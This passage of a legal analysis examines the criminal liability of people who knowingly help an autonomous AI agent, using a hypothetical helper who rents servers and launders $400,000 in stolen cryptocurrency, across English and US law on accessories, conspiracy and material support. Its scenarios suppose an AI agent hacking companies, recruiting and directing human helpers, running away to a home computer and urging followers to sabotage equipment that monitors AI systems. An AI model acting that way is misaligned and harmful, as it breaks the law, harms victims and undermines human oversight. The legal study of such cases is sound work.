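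Section 45 fits each version of Dana who knows what the servers are for, including the one who helps only out of pity. Section 46 would be useful if she knew the agent would commit some kind of computer crime or fraud but did not know which. Prosecutors used it this way in a case published by the National Archives, accusing two people of supplying benzocaine, hydrochloric acid and other chemicals as cutting agents for illegal drugs. The charge did not have to specify whether the buyers dealt in Class A or Class B drugs.

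The rules on proof in section 47 come close to solving the problem of the missing principal. For section 45, it is enough that Dana believed "an act would be done which would amount to the commission of that offence". Hacking requires a guilty mind, which the agent may not have in law. But section 47(5) lets the prosecutor rely on Dana's state of mind instead, by showing that she would have the fault the offence requires if she did the act herself. She would, because she knows that the companies have not given permission. Under section 47(6), the court must assume that she can do the act, so it does not matter that she does not know how to hack a computer.

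The defence could still argue that software cannot do "an act" that would "amount to" an offence, since only a person can commit one. The statute does not specify who must do the act. Courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and in 2007 Parliament was surely thinking of human criminals. But section 47 already allows for someone who does the act without a guilty mind, and the helper expects the same harm whether a person or software does the act. The prosecution has the stronger argument, but a lawyer could not safely predict whether Dana would be convicted.

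The Act also covers some conduct that an ordinary accessory charge might not. Assistance includes taking steps to reduce the chance of criminal proceedings, so a helper who arranges in advance to hide evidence of an agent's actions could be guilty. Dana could be abroad when she helps, provided she knows or believes that the break-ins might take place at least partly in England or Wales. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the offence she expected. She has a defence if she proves that she acted reasonably, and the court must consider her purpose and the seriousness of the offence. The Dana who believes in freedom for AI systems might raise this defence, but it is unlikely to succeed because she helped to rob companies.

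The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) criticised the drafting of the offences, calling them "tortuous", a word taken from a Court of Appeal judgment. A judge would have to explain these provisions to a jury and then add a new question about AI.

The Model Penal Code has a narrower equivalent. Under section 5.01(3), a person who tries to aid another person's crime is guilty of attempt even if the other never commits or attempts it. The aid must be of a kind that would make the helper an accomplice "if the crime were committed by such other person". If Dana thinks she is helping a human hacker, the section fits her quite well, because a court judges an attempt largely on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. If she knows she is helping an AI, there is no "other person" even on the facts as she believes them. A helper who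 knows that the agent is an AI therefore has a better defence than one whom it has fooled, which is presumably the opposite of what a legislature would want if it aimed to deter knowing helpers.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook tests the present law against five situations. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme that the user never wanted. In the others, a user deliberately orders a crime, investigators cannot identify the user, several users share control, or a team of agents divides up the work. For each, Krook considers the user, the agent, the developer and the human the agent hires, which makes twenty outcomes.

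| Situation | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent departs from a lawful request | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Liable | Not liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
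| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Not liable | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook's totals of one clear, ten conditional and nine negative results add up only if two of the three "unlikely" or "very unlikely" results for developers are counted as conditional and the third as negative. The total of nine is also less alarming than it looks. Five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any situation under current law. In every row, the hired human can be liable if he or she knows enough, so a negative result does not mean that everybody escapes liability.

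On Krook's analysis, the law has no gap for knowing helpers. There would be a gap only if the lack of a human principal defeated the accessory charge, and Krook does not think it does. Of the five situations, the pyramid scheme shows the problem most clearly, because the user is innocent and the agent acted on its own. The count does not measure how often each situation would arise, so it cannot show how many crimes would go unpunished.

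Some of Krook's statements of English law are also out of date. He uses the rule from *Chan Wing-siu*, which the Supreme Court abandoned in *Jogee*. He also writes, citing a 2006 Law Commission report, that hired helpers would generally be immune if the user decided not to go through with a bank robbery. According to the Law Commission, Parliament adopted that report's recommendations in Part 2 of the 2007 Act, so the helpers can now be guilty even if nobody robs the bank.

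### Three possible repairs

A court or legislature that wanted to convict Dana could treat the AI agent as an instrument, treat it as an offender, or stop requiring a guilty principal.

**Treating the agent as an instrument** would need the least new law. Capps gives the example of people who hit a victim with a fist, a baseball bat, an elaborate machine, a programmed robot or a trained gorilla. The reasons for punishing them are the same in each case, and it would be absurd to acquit the gorilla's owner because the gorilla swung its own arm. The same reasoning could apply to a person who uses an AI agent.

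This works when a human user has ordered a crime. It works less well for Dana, who did not train the agent or choose its targets. If everyone who helped keep it running counted as using it, a person who paid for one day's server time could be the principal in every break-in the agent carried out from that server. The requirement of a guilty mind would exclude people who did not know what they were paying for, but it would not distinguish a minor helper from the person who launched the attack. Alldridge raises a related objection to the innocent agency doctrine itself, arguing that it strains the principle of legality by convicting people as perpetrators of acts they did not perform. That principle requires the law to define a crime before anyone can be punished for it. Saying that Dana hacked a company when she only rented a server might strain the principle in this way.

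**Treating the agent as an offender** would mean that Dana could be its accessory. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli legal scholar whom Krook cites, argued in 2010 that criminal responsibility needs only a criminal act and the mental state that the offence requires, and that a machine could have both without feelings or a conscience. The law can already convict companies, which are not human either.

Krook replies that nobody can usefully punish an AI agent. Banning one copy achieves little when a user can start another, and banning the whole model also punishes copies that did nothing wrong. AI agents have no bodies to imprison, and Krook doubts that they can feel guilt. Krook also mentions a proposal for a separate system of penalties for AI, outside the criminal law, but breaking its rules would not be an offence that Dana could aid unless a legislature made it one.

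These are good reasons not to put AI agents on trial, but they do not settle whether an agent could count as the principal when a court tries Dana. A court can try an accessory without anyone punishing the principal. A legislature could declare that, for this purpose only, an AI system's conduct counts as whatever offence it would be if a person had done it.

Proof would be harder if the offence requires intent, because the prosecutor would have to prove the AI's intent as well as Dana's. English law solves a similar problem for companies by looking at the state of mind of the senior people who control them, but an autonomous AI agent has no such people. The jury might have to infer its intent from its messages, some of which could be lies.

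State laws that deny AI systems legal personhood could be another obstacle, since a court in Idaho or Utah, for example, could hardly treat an AI system as a "person" who commits crimes. Congress could still write a different rule for federal offences, and a state legislature might still be able to make a rule that refers to an AI system's conduct without calling it a person. But a judge could read the personhood laws as evidence that the legislature did not want AI systems treated as offenders.

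Capps recommends **dropping the need for a guilty principal** for accomplices generally, for reasons unconnected with AI. Capps argues that people deserve blame only for what they themselves do, so an accomplice should answer for the act of helping and not for somebody else's act. American law has already moved part of the way. Suppose Alice hires Peter to punch Violet, knowing that Violet has a medical condition that will make the punch fatal. Peter does not know about the condition. Many American courts would now judge each by their own state of mind, convict Alice of murder and Peter of a lesser crime, and allow each their own defences. But every American jurisdiction still treats the accomplice as if she had performed the principal's physical act.

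Capps would remove this last step as well. Theft, for example, would cover anyone who has the guilty mind for theft and whose action is a reason that someone else's property was taken. Alice would then be guilty of her own theft when she pays Peter. Under hacking statutes rewritten in the same way, Dana would be guilty if she had the required intent and a break-in happened because of her help, whether or not the intruder was a person.

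The objection is that this would require rewriting much of the criminal law to address a problem that no court has yet faced. Capps acknowledges that the overhaul would be radical, and scholars do not even agree on whether an accomplice must causally contribute to the crime. The change also fits some existing offences poorly, since it sounds strange to say that a person who pays a witness to lie has personally committed perjury. Capps answers that lawmakers should define crimes by the wrong they want to prevent, not by the ordinary meaning of the crimes' names.

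English law has taken a more modest approach, keeping accessory liability and adding separate offences of assistance. The Law Commission later proposed a wider reform, which the NCJRS Virtual Library's abstract of *Participating in Crime* (2007) describes as a statutory scheme to replace the common law on both accessories and innocent agents. The government accepted the proposals but decided not to implement them, so the old case law still applies.

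A separate offence can also carry a lower penalty and a more accurate name. Baker, in *Conceptualizing Inchoate Complicity*, argues for lesser offences of this kind as an alternative to convicting a helper of the full crime. The drawback is that such an offence can punish someone based on what she believed would happen, even when no harm follows. There would be a good deal of evidence of that belief in the case of Dana, who received $400,000 in stolen cryptocurrency from the agent before converting it. If a helper merely rented a server to an AI agent that talked about hacking, a jury might have little evidence except the conversation.

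## Conspiracy with an AI system and with other helpers

American federal law has no general equivalent of the Serious Crime Act 2007, so federal prosecutors often use *conspiracy* to charge people over a crime that has not yet happened. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the conspirators can be guilty even if nobody carries out the plan. The charge seems to fit Dana's agreement to support an AI agent's future break-ins, but a conspiracy needs at least two parties, and the other party to her agreement is software.

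The general federal conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, applies when "two or more persons" conspire to commit a federal offence and at least one of them does something to bring it about. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020) explains that this *overt act* need not be a crime, so paying for a month of server time would be enough. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but some other conspiracy statutes, such as the one on money laundering, carry the same penalty as the planned crime. If the conspirators commit the planned crime, a court can punish them for both the crime and the conspiracy.

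The US Supreme Court has given several reasons for punishing the agreement separately. People who plan a crime together are more likely to succeed and less likely to back out, and they can carry out more complicated crimes than one person could. A criminal group may also commit crimes it did not originally plan. Much of this could be true of a person working with an AI agent. The agent could answer Dana's doubts at any hour and do technical work that she can't.

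### Whether one person and one AI agent can conspire

The word "persons" is an obstacle here, as in the hacking statute, because it includes companies but not software. Federal courts also follow a *bilateral* rule, which requires at least two parties to genuinely intend the crime.

This rule often matters when one of the parties is working for the police. In the Fifth Circuit's *Sears v. United States* (1965), Julian Sears, a Georgia sheriff, agreed to protect an illegal whisky business for $250 a week and to warn the distiller, Dorsey Davis, about federal agents. Davis was working for those agents. The court held that Sears could not conspire with Davis alone, because Davis secretly meant the plan to fail. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, still has a model jury instruction on this point, *11.7 Conspiracy—Sears Charge* (2019).

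Davis was only pretending, whereas Dana's agent really is breaking into computers. The agent is more like Richard Fields in *Regle v. State*, a 1970 decision of the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland. Fields and Joseph Regle planned to rob a restaurant and talked about killing two of its employees. Two of the other men involved were a police informer and an undercover officer, and it was unclear whether the man who sold them a shotgun had joined the plot. State psychiatrists had found Fields insane. The court held that two people cannot form a conspiracy if one of them is insane, so it reversed Regle's conspiracy conviction and allowed a retrial. Fields had helped plan the robbery, but in law he could not form a criminal intent.

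The same reasoning would protect Dana, because an AI agent has no guilty mind in law either. But Regle's case is not a strong precedent. In *Gardner v. State*, the same court later said it had "stretched" an older rule there, relying on the legal fiction that an insane person cannot form a criminal intent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer a way to deal with the AI agent's lack of a guilty mind. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state, because courts infer it, impute it and sometimes rely on a fiction to allocate blame and manage risk. A court that accepted this argument could infer the agent's intent from its messages and choice of targets. But Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems are not legal persons, so Dana could still rely on the wording of § 371.

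### The one-person company

A company with a single owner is the reverse of an AI agent, because it is a legal person but has no mind apart from its owner's. Gary Stevens owned four Florida companies and was the only person who acted for them on a contract to build a storage system for a naval shipyard. He claimed payment for work the companies had not done. The jury asked whether a man could conspire with his own company, and the trial judge said he could. In *United States v. Gary S. Stevens* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit disagreed and reversed his conspiracy conviction, but upheld his convictions for fraud and false statements.

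Both sides in Dana's trial could cite this case. The defense could rely on the holding that a sole owner cannot conspire with his company "in the absence of another human actor", because Dana is the only human in her agreement. The prosecutor could reply that the court also explained that the danger of conspiracy comes from "the creative interaction of two autonomous minds". Stevens's companies could not suggest anything he had not already thought of, but an AI agent could propose a new victim or advise Dana to convert the $400,000 in smaller sums. The prosecutor could also argue that the judges wrote "human" in 1990 only because no other kind of independent partner existed.

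The defence has the easier argument because it needs only the words of the statute and the court's holding, while the prosecutor has to persuade a judge to extend a criminal statute to a kind of party that Congress never mentioned.

### Where one guilty mind is enough

Some American states no longer require a second guilty mind. Under *Model Penal Code sec. 5.03*, a person is guilty of conspiracy if, in order to promote a crime, he agrees with "another person or persons" to commit it or help with it. Only the defendant's own intent matters under this *one-sided* (unilateral) rule. Sears would be guilty under it even though Davis was an informer, and so would Regle even though Fields was insane. New Jersey's version, *2C:5-3 Incapacity, Irresponsibility or Immunity of Party to Conspiracy*, makes it immaterial that the person the defendant conspires with "is irresponsible".

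Supporters of the two-sided rule can argue that a pretended agreement creates none of the special danger of a criminal group. A treatise chapter, *§ 29.06 "Plurality" Requirement*, gives the reply that someone who plots a murder with an undercover officer is just as dangerous as someone who plots with a real accomplice. The official *Commentary on §705-523* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes explains that Hawaii adopted its one-sided rule because the danger of joint action stays much the same even if the state cannot successfully prosecute one of the conspirators. This reasoning fits an AI agent better than an informer, because the agent actually carries out the break-ins.

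Dana would still have a defence in a one-sided state, because the Model Penal Code and the New Jersey statute require a second person, though that person need not have a guilty mind.

England's *Criminal Law Act 1977* also requires an agreement with "any other person or persons". Under section 2, a defendant is not guilty of conspiracy if the only other party is a child under the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten. Since Parliament chose not to punish an adult for agreeing with a nine-year-old, who is a person, a court would probably hesitate to punish an adult for agreeing with software. An English prosecutor would do better to charge Dana under the Serious Crime Act.

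### Several helpers and one AI agent

Suppose the agent has two more human helpers. Marcus opens bank accounts in his own name, and Priya collects computer equipment that the agent ordered. Three humans are enough for a conspiracy, but at least two of them must have agreed with each other.

The leading American case is *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown fraudulently obtained government-backed loans for at least eight separate groups, and prosecutors charged them all with a single conspiracy. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions, comparing the groups to spokes of a wheel that met at Brown, the hub, but had no rim to connect them. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's example of thieves, who do not become partners just because they all sell to the same *fence*, a dealer in stolen goods, and know what he is.

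Each of Brown's groups had at least conspired with Brown, so the government could have charged several smaller conspiracies. If an AI agent takes Brown's place as the hub and no agreement links the helpers to one another, each helper has agreed only with software, and there may be no conspiracy.

Courts decide whether there is a rim by looking for a common goal, overlapping roles and mutual dependence. One test is whether each defendant knew, or had reason to know, that his own benefits probably depended on the success of the whole operation. Marcus and Dana would probably meet this test if Dana needs Marcus's accounts to receive the dollars.

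Helpers can conspire with each other without having met. Sheriff Sears had no contact with the two other men involved with the still, and Davis never told him their names. But a tape recording showed Sears knew that Davis was not working alone. The Fifth Circuit held that this knowledge, together with his intention to help the others, connected him to a conspiracy with them, even though his only link to them was an informer who could not be a conspirator himself. By the same logic, an AI agent could connect two people who never communicate. The agent might tell Dana that a man is opening accounts for her dollars, and tell Marcus where the dollars come from. Dana's case could differ from Sears's, however, because she may know that other helpers exist without intending to help them.

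If the agent puts all three in a group chat, membership alone is not enough to prove that they conspired with one another, because associating with conspirators is not the same as agreeing with them. If Priya answers only the messages that the agent addresses to her, she may not have agreed to anything with the other two. But if Marcus writes that his account will be ready on Friday, and Dana answers that she will wait until then to convert the money, a jury could easily find an agreement between them. An arrangement to split a fee or to warn each other about the police would be even stronger evidence.

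If Priya has joined the conspiracy and changes her mind, she must make her departure clear to her fellow conspirators or report the scheme to the authorities to end her liability. Muting the chat is not enough, and telling only the agent might not be, since the agent is not a conspirator.

The prosecutor must also identify a crime that the humans agreed to commit. Converting the stolen cryptocurrency is the best candidate, because Dana and Marcus would do it themselves. The defence could still dispute whether money is the proceeds of a crime if no human stole it. American prosecutors have brought conspiracy charges against people who hosted laptops for North Korean remote workers, but the people being helped in those cases were human.

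An agreement to support future break-ins is harder to charge. The plan, if carried out, would have to satisfy every element of an offence, and a break-in by an AI agent may not. The English statute is narrower still, because the agreed conduct must involve an offence "by one or more of the parties to the agreement". In *R v Kenning* (2008), a case about a shop that sold equipment for growing cannabis, the Court of Appeal held that an agreement to aid and abet somebody else's offence is not a criminal conspiracy. If the agent does all the hacking and the humans only supply it, they might not be guilty of conspiring to hack, even if they agreed on every detail.

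### Crimes committed by fellow conspirators

Under the *Pinkerton* rule in American federal law, each conspirator is liable for any foreseeable crime that another conspirator commits to further the plan. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for tax offences that his brother Walter committed as part of their illegal whisky business while Daniel was in prison. If Marcus forges an identity document to open an account, his co-conspirator Dana could be guilty of the forgery without having known about it.

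The rule may not cover what the AI agent does, because the agent is not a conspirator and its break-ins may not be crimes. The prosecutor's best authority is a remark by the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland in Regle's case that, once a conspiracy exists, the insanity of the member who commits the crime would not excuse the others. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that takes part in a conspiracy between humans. But the remark was not necessary to the decision, and it concerned a human conspirator.

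Even if a court extended the rule, it would cover only foreseeable crimes. Anyone the agent had told about the earlier break-ins could foresee more of them. If the agent began blackmailing hospital patients with their medical records, Dana would have a better argument that she could not have foreseen it.

The Model Penal Code does not include the *Pinkerton* rule. English law has no close equivalent now that the Supreme Court has abandoned the *Chan Wing-siu* rule.

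### A human user behind the agent

If a user ordered the break-ins, Dana could conspire with that user, and the agent would be like a messenger carrying the agreement between them. But Dana must know that there is a person to agree with. If the agent writes that its owner wants two more servers by Monday, and she rents them, a jury could infer an agreement with the owner even if she never learns his name. If the agent tells her that no human directs it, and she believes this, she has agreed only with software. An ordinary accessory charge requires no agreement, so it is the better charge if Dana has never heard of the user.

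Knowing about the user might not be enough to make Dana a conspirator either. In American drug cases, a single small sale does not make the buyer and seller conspirators, because one wants only to buy and the other only to sell. Courts treat sales on credit, payment by commission and warnings about the police as signs of a partnership. If Dana is paid, her 15% is a commission. If she is unpaid, the prosecutor would need other evidence that she had joined the user's plan, such as her advising him on how to avoid detection.

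If Dana did conspire with the user, *Pinkerton* could make her guilty of break-ins that had nothing to do with her servers. An accessory charge would normally cover only the crimes she helped with.

### What attempt covers instead

An attempt charge does not require a second party. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, but the hacking and money-laundering statutes both cover attempts. A prosecutor must show that Dana intended the crime and took a *substantial step* towards committing it, which is more than the overt act that § 371 requires. If a cryptocurrency exchange blocked her $400,000 transaction after she submitted it, she could be guilty of attempted money laundering, and the exchange's intervention would not be a defence.

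Renting servers for future break-ins fits the offence of attempt poorly, because Dana is not trying to break into a computer herself and a court might regard the rental as mere preparation. In England, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. It also excludes attempts to conspire and attempts to aid and abet, so a prosecutor who cannot prove that Dana conspired with the agent cannot charge her with attempting to conspire instead. The prosecutor could still use section 45 of the Serious Crime Act. A US federal prosecutor has no similar general offence to use against someone who rents a server, deals with no other human and is caught before the break-in.

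## Material-support and sanctions laws

US federal law can apply to that person if the planned break-in is on a list of especially serious crimes. Two statutes that Congress passed in the 1990s to fight terrorism make it a crime to give *material support*, which covers money, equipment, services, training, labour and almost anything else of use. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code applies to support for particular crimes, and Section 2339B applies to support for foreign organizations that the government has officially listed, or *designated*. Economic sanctions similarly make it a crime to deal with a foreign person or group that the Treasury has named.

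Under any of these laws Dana would be the principal in her own offence, so the prosecutor would not need to identify someone else whose crime she aided. But the lack of a human behind the AI agent makes other elements harder to prove. Section 2339A requires a "violation" of another statute, § 2339B requires an "organization", and sanctions require a foreign person or country with an interest in property.

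### Support for a listed crime

*Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle 2023), an overview for the US Congress, sets out the elements of § 2339A. The defendant must have provided material support or concealed its nature, location, source or ownership. The defendant must also have known or intended that the support would help someone prepare or carry out a listed crime, or conceal an escape after one.

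Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", apart from medicine and religious materials. Dana's servers clearly qualify, and so does converting cryptocurrency, since the definition includes financial services. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if somebody dies as a result. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties.

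The listed crime does not have to take place. As Doyle reports, the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Hassoun* (2007) that the government need not prove every element of the planned crime, because the statute covers support given in preparation for it. The planned crime also does not need a terrorist purpose. Section 2339A takes part of its list from the definition of a "federal crime of terrorism". That definition lists offences and also requires that the offence be calculated to influence a government or retaliate against it, but section 2339A refers only to the list, so a crime committed purely out of greed can count. The lack of a political aim would still help Dana at sentencing, because the large increase that federal guidelines recommend for terrorism applies only when the planned crime had such an aim.

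Most hacking is not on the list. The U.S. Code includes only two offences from the federal hacking statute. One concerns national-defence secrets and similar restricted information. The other concerns a person who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer, and it counts only if the damage leads to at least one of these harms:

- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
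- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a computer that the federal government uses for justice, defence or national security
- damage to ten or more computers within a year.

The hacking statute lists a sixth harm, a financial loss of at least $5,000, but the terrorism list omits it, along with the ordinary offences of breaking into a computer to copy information or commit fraud. If Dana's AI agent only steals cryptocurrency, § 2339A does not apply, regardless of the amount.

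The answer changes if the agent encrypts a hospital's records and demands a ransom. It might also change if the agent erases the activity logs of ten companies to hide its thefts, because the U.S. Code defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. But Dana would have to know or intend that her servers would help with this kind of attack. Knowing only that the agent steals money would not be enough.

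Section 2339A is better suited to cases involving the most dangerous agents. Its list of offences includes those involving biological weapons and the destruction of energy facilities, so a person who knowingly buys laboratory equipment for an agent that is planning an epidemic could be charged before anyone falls ill.

### Whether an AI agent can commit a "violation"

Even when an attack is of a listed kind, the defence can argue that it is not a "violation" if only software carries it out. This argument again depends on the word "whoever" in the hacking statute. The Dictionary Act, which Doyle cites for the word's meaning, extends it to companies but not to software.

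The federal hacking statute's definition of "person" gives prosecutors a weak argument that an AI agent can be an offender. The definition ends with "legal or other entity", and an AI agent, though not a legal entity, might be an "other" one. But the phrase follows a list of individuals, firms, corporations, educational and financial institutions, and government bodies, and courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only similar things. The statute also uses "whoever" rather than "person" for the offender, so the definition may not apply.

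*Hassoun* allows a conviction before the planned crime is complete, but the plan must still be for something that would be a crime, so this problem remains. Section 2339A has no equivalent of section 47 of the Serious Crime Act in England, which lets a prosecutor use the helper's guilty mind in place of the AI agent's. The federal prosecutor's best answer would be § 2(b), which treats a person who willfully causes a forbidden act as having committed it. If Dana's servers would cause the attack on the hospital, the attack would be her own violation, and the servers would be support for it. This argument is awkward because it makes Dana a supporter of her own crime, and a prosecutor who could prove it might as well charge her with the hacking.

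None of this matters if a human user ordered the attack, because the user's conduct is a violation in the ordinary sense. Section 2339A would then apply to Dana as long as she knew what the user or the agent planned.

A related offence, § 2339, punishes people who harbour terrorists, and it is even less useful. It covers anyone who hides a "person" who has committed or is about to commit certain crimes, which do not include hacking. An AI agent is not a "person", so someone who keeps a runaway agent on a home computer does not commit this offence, whatever the agent has done.

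### Support for a designated organization

Section 2339B makes it a crime to knowingly provide material support to a foreign terrorist organization. The defendant must know either that the government has designated the group or that it engages, or has engaged, in terrorism. No crime need be planned, and the defendant need not intend to further anything illegal. A House of Representatives committee justified this rule in 1995 on the grounds that money is *fungible*, meaning that a dollar given for a group's clinic frees another dollar for its bombs. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

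If a financial institution learns that it holds money in which such an organization has an interest, the statute also requires it to keep the money and report it. The civil penalty for knowingly failing to do so is $50,000 or twice the amount, whichever is greater, so a bank that knowingly failed to keep and report Dana's $400,000 would face a penalty of $800,000.

The section is better read as forbidding support only to organizations on the list. Its heading refers to "designated" organizations, and the passage about terrorism concerns what the defendant must know. A defendant who knew about a listed organization's bombings can therefore be convicted even if she had never seen the list. Doyle instead describes groups that the defendant knows to engage in terrorism as a second class of forbidden recipient, alongside designated ones. Under that reading, an AI system might qualify without being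 on any list.

The Council on Foreign Relations counts more than eighty groups on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of foreign terrorist organizations*, the Secretary of State can add a group only after making three findings, and Dana's agent would probably fail two of them:

- **It is a foreign organization.** One AI agent working alone is hardly an organization. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board at OpenAI looked more like one, but they were copies of an American company's software. It is also unclear what would make software foreign. An agent might come from a laboratory in California, run on a server in Frankfurt and move to Singapore overnight.
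- **It engages in terrorism or terrorist activity, or has the capability and intent to do so.** One definition requires politically motivated violence. The other covers acts such as hijacking, hostage-taking, assassination and the use of weapons, and it excludes using explosives, firearms or other dangerous devices merely for personal monetary gain. Stealing cryptocurrency fits neither.
- **It threatens the security of US nationals or the national security of the United States.** National security here includes economic interests, so an agent that stole on a large enough scale might meet this condition.

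An agent planning a biological attack would probably satisfy the last two conditions, at least if a court accepted that software can have "intent". The first condition would still be an obstacle. Congress could remove it by amending the statute, but the Secretary of State cannot do so by calling a program an organization.

If the Secretary designated an AI system anyway, it is unclear who could challenge the designation. An organization can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn its designation, but an AI system cannot sue. Dana couldn't challenge the designation at her trial either, because the law bars defendants charged with material support from doing so. A judge might therefore never review whether software can be an organization, unless a court allowed the system's developer to bring the case.

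Section 2339B is much more likely to apply when an AI agent works for a human group already on the list. Suppose such a group uses an agent to collect donations and rent servers, and the agent tells Dana whom it works for. If Dana then helps the agent, she supports the group and commits the same offence as someone who hands cash to its courier. The agent would not be autonomous in the narrow sense, because humans direct it.

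English law has similar offences in the Terrorism Act 2000. The Act defines an "organisation" to include any association or combination of persons, so a minister who wanted to ban an AI system would face much the same difficulty as the US Secretary of State. But its definition of terrorism covers serious disruption of an electronic system and does not expressly require a human to cause it. The disruption must be meant to influence a government or intimidate the public, and must have a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose. Section 15 makes it an offence to provide money while knowing, or having reasonable cause to suspect, that it may be used for terrorism, even if no banned organisation is involved. It would not cover funding an AI agent that steals for financial gain. But if the agent shut down a power grid to force a change in government policy, section 15 might be more useful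 to an English prosecutor than § 2339A would be to an American one.

### Acting with an organization or independently of it

People can advance an organization's aims without having anything to do with it, and American courts have had to decide when that counts as support. The leading case is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs, several groups and individuals, wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which were fighting for separate states in Turkey and Sri Lanka. The United States had designated both as terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs said they would support only peaceful activities, such as teaching members to use international law to settle disputes and to petition the United Nations.

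The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could forbid this. It also read the statute narrowly, as covering only support that a person coordinates with the organization or gives under its direction. Anyone may independently write an article arguing that the Tamil Tigers are freedom fighters.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied that line to a bomber in *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026), decided on 21 April. Akayed Ullah had watched online videos in which the terrorist group ISIS urged its supporters to attack the United States. He built a pipe bomb, filled it with metal screws, and wrote an ISIS slogan in his passport and on the box that held his equipment. On 11 December 2017 he strapped the bomb to his chest and set it off in a crowded pedestrian tunnel beside the Times Square subway station. Nobody died, but shrapnel wounded people nearby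 and others suffered hearing loss. He told detectives that he had acted "on behalf of the Islamic State", though he had never been in contact with the group.

A jury convicted Ullah on six counts, including a charge under § 2339B that he had given ISIS a fighter (himself) and a service (the bombing). The appeals court reversed the § 2339B conviction by two votes to one. Judge Pérez relied on a passage that Congress added in 2004, under which a person counts as "personnel" only if he works under the organization's "direction or control". People who act "entirely independently" to advance its goals do not count. Ullah thought of himself as an ISIS soldier, but he was not under its direction, because ISIS did not know he existed, had no reason to expect him to obey, and could have done nothing if he had ignored the videos.

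Pérez also reasoned that people must learn an organization's goals somewhere before they can act to advance them, so the exception would protect no one if watching a public video ended a person's independence. The charge of providing a service failed for the same reason, because the Supreme Court had said in *Humanitarian Law Project* that a service requires a connection with the group.

Judge Menashi dissented, arguing that "direction" must mean something less than "control", or Congress would not have used both words. Ullah attacked because ISIS had told its supporters to attack the United States. He was perhaps *mostly* independent, but the exception is for people who act *entirely* independently. If ISIS had sent Ullah the same vague instruction in a private message, Menashi wrote, nobody would call him independent, even though he would know no more about when or where to attack.

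The ruling made no practical difference to Ullah because the court upheld his other convictions. He is still serving three concurrent life sentences, to be followed by another 30 years.

The ruling may matter more to other defendants. *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'* (Beck, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues that it in effect requires direct communication with the terrorist group, and that investigators may now have to wait longer before they can get a search warrant or make an arrest. This slightly overstates the holding, because the majority said in a footnote that it was not ruling out direction through any particular medium, including YouTube, only finding that these videos did not direct Ullah. But the concern about delayed investigations is reasonable, since private messages are the most obvious proof of direction and terrorist groups often encrypt them.

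Beck and colleagues suggest § 2339A as an alternative, though they acknowledge it requires proof that the defendant knew of a specific listed crime. They also write that prosecutors charged Ullah under § 2339A, but the six counts the court lists do not include it.

Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, has been more willing to treat a public message as direction from a terrorist group. Thomas Osadzinski, a student in Chicago, wrote a program to copy ISIS propaganda and repost it when the messaging service Telegram removed it. He discussed the plan with undercover FBI agents, but the government had no evidence that he had been in touch with ISIS. The court upheld his conviction because he was following instructions in an ISIS video. Beck and colleagues think that prosecutors could not have brought that case under the reasoning in *Ullah*. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, the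 law may depend on where the defendant is tried.

### Taking orders from an AI

If Congress changed the law and the government designated an AI agent, *Ullah* would not help Dana. She provides servers and money-changing at the agent's request, and the Supreme Court has said that a person cannot give an organization supplies such as weapons and lodging independently of it. *Ullah* would not help Priya either. She collects equipment the agent has ordered, and the agent knows who she is, gives her specific tasks and can stop paying her if she refuses. Even Judge Pérez would probably call that working under the agent's direction.

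An admirer who never contacts the agent has a better defence. If the agent publishes an appeal for people to sabotage the equipment that monitors AI systems, and an admirer smashes some, his case resembles Ullah's. He is guilty of destroying property but probably not of material support, at least in a court that follows the Second Circuit. If he instead writes a program to spread copies of the appeal, his case resembles Osadzinski's.

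The result would change if he sent $500 to a cryptocurrency address printed in the appeal. The rule about direction and control limits charges of providing personnel or services, not money, so his donation would not count as an independent act even if he had never communicated with the agent.

AI agents could also make it harder to tell a broadcast from an order. ISIS made one video for everybody, but an agent could write separately to 50,000 followers, keep track of their replies, and give each a task suited to their job and temperament. It would then know that each follower existed, and could praise them or cut them off depending on whether they obeyed. Those facts were missing in *Ullah*. But if the agent sent everyone the same text with only the first name changed, a court might well treat it as a broadcast.

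### Economic sanctions

Sanctions don't require proof of terrorism. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the main list of people and groups whose property Americans must not deal in. Some organizations are on both this list and the State Department's list of terrorist organizations. The State Department removed HTS, a Syrian group, from its list, but the group was still under terrorism sanctions at the time of writing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

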